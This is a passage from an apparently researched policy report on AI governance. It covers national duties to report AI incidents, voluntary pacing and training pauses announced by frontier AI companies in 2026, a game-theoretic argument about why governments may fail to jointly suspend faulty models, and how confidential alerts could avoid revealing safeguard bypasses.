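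Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents, although EU law covers France and Germany. Deadlines differ widely: six hours in Indian cybersecurity guidelines, 72 hours for Brazilian courts, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code of practice. Only three provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it, and two of them are European. No country requires reports of near misses, which are often the best early warning.

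Nobody has the job of putting together incident reports from different countries. If the same fault caused minor incidents in six countries, each authority would see only its own. An international body that collected these reports would be useful even without the power to suspend a model.

The study left out the United States, China and all national security rules, so it can't show whether the countries with frontier developers could agree. The incompatible rules it describes are those in place in July, and they may have changed since. Governments could still start sending alerts before harmonising their laws, by agreeing on a short list of dangers just for alerts. Zhang and colleagues show that China's AI safety framework, the EU's code and California's law all mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so governments might agree more easily on the list than on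 how to respond.

### Voluntary pacing and pauses

AI companies have offered to act together without waiting for such an agreement. Perez recounts that 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that the companies host outside evaluators and coordinate checkpoints based on what models can do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluators. President Trump signed the voluntary accord with the leading companies in September.

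On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced further steps by Anthropic. The company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

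Companies can take these steps much faster than governments can negotiate a treaty, and they know their own models best. But Perez points out that pacing concerns how quickly companies develop new models, while a suspension has to stop one already in use. Slower development would give testers more time and might make emergencies rarer, but it would not help an authority quickly stop a released model after discovering a fault.

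A pause by one company may also achieve little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because its rivals can carry on. The White House accord is also voluntary and gives other governments no right to a warning.

The evaluators could be more valuable internationally than the pauses. If evaluators were allowed to report a serious fault to several governments at once, foreign authorities would no longer depend on the developer's country to tell them about it. The companies would have to agree to this explicitly, and the United States might object.

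### Why governments might not cooperate

Governments may fail to act even when they all want a danger contained. Suppose five countries each have a developer whose model contains the same fault, and the five models together create a 5% chance of an attack that does $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2.5 billion, or $500 million for each country if they share it equally. Suspending one model for ten days costs its home country $200 million and removes a fifth of the danger. This lowers the expected harm by $500 million, but the country that acts gets only $100 million of that benefit, so none will act alone.

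If all five countries suspend their models, each has a net gain of $300 million. But a country that keeps its own model running while the other four suspend theirs gains $400 million and pays nothing, and its developer may also win customers from the other developers. If attackers move to the model that stayed online, all five countries gain less.

An alert alone would not solve this problem, because each government would know about the danger and still prefer to wait. An agreement would work better if each country's suspension took effect only when the others also acted, and if members could block a holdout country's model within their own borders. Governments would have to settle these terms beforehand, because they would be hard to arrange within hours.

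Rivalry makes such an agreement less likely, particularly between the United States and China. Each might suspect the other of exaggerating a danger to slow its companies down, or of using a joint assessment to learn how its models work. But rivals have agreed on warnings before. Only five months after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and both the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. They had just seen radiation cross borders, however, and an AI agreement may have to wait for a similar shock.

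Like a published suspension order, an alert can reveal a bypass or an intelligence source. The health rules partly address this by having WHO share early information with governments in confidence. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* reports that 24 American events appeared on a secure WHO website in the system's first years, including an oil spill and the contamination of heparin, a blood thinner.

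An AI alert could likewise leave out the method at first and give the model's name, the kind of danger, the measure taken and a person to call. That is enough for a water utility's regulator to start preparing. Once a hosted model is offline, nobody can use the bypass on it, and millions of users already know that something is wrong. The main risk is that the same method works on other companies' models, so their developers should get the details first and have perhaps a few days to fix the fault before more governments receive them. If the fault is in an open-weight model, no repair will reach all the copies, and officials will have to decide how many people they can safely tell.
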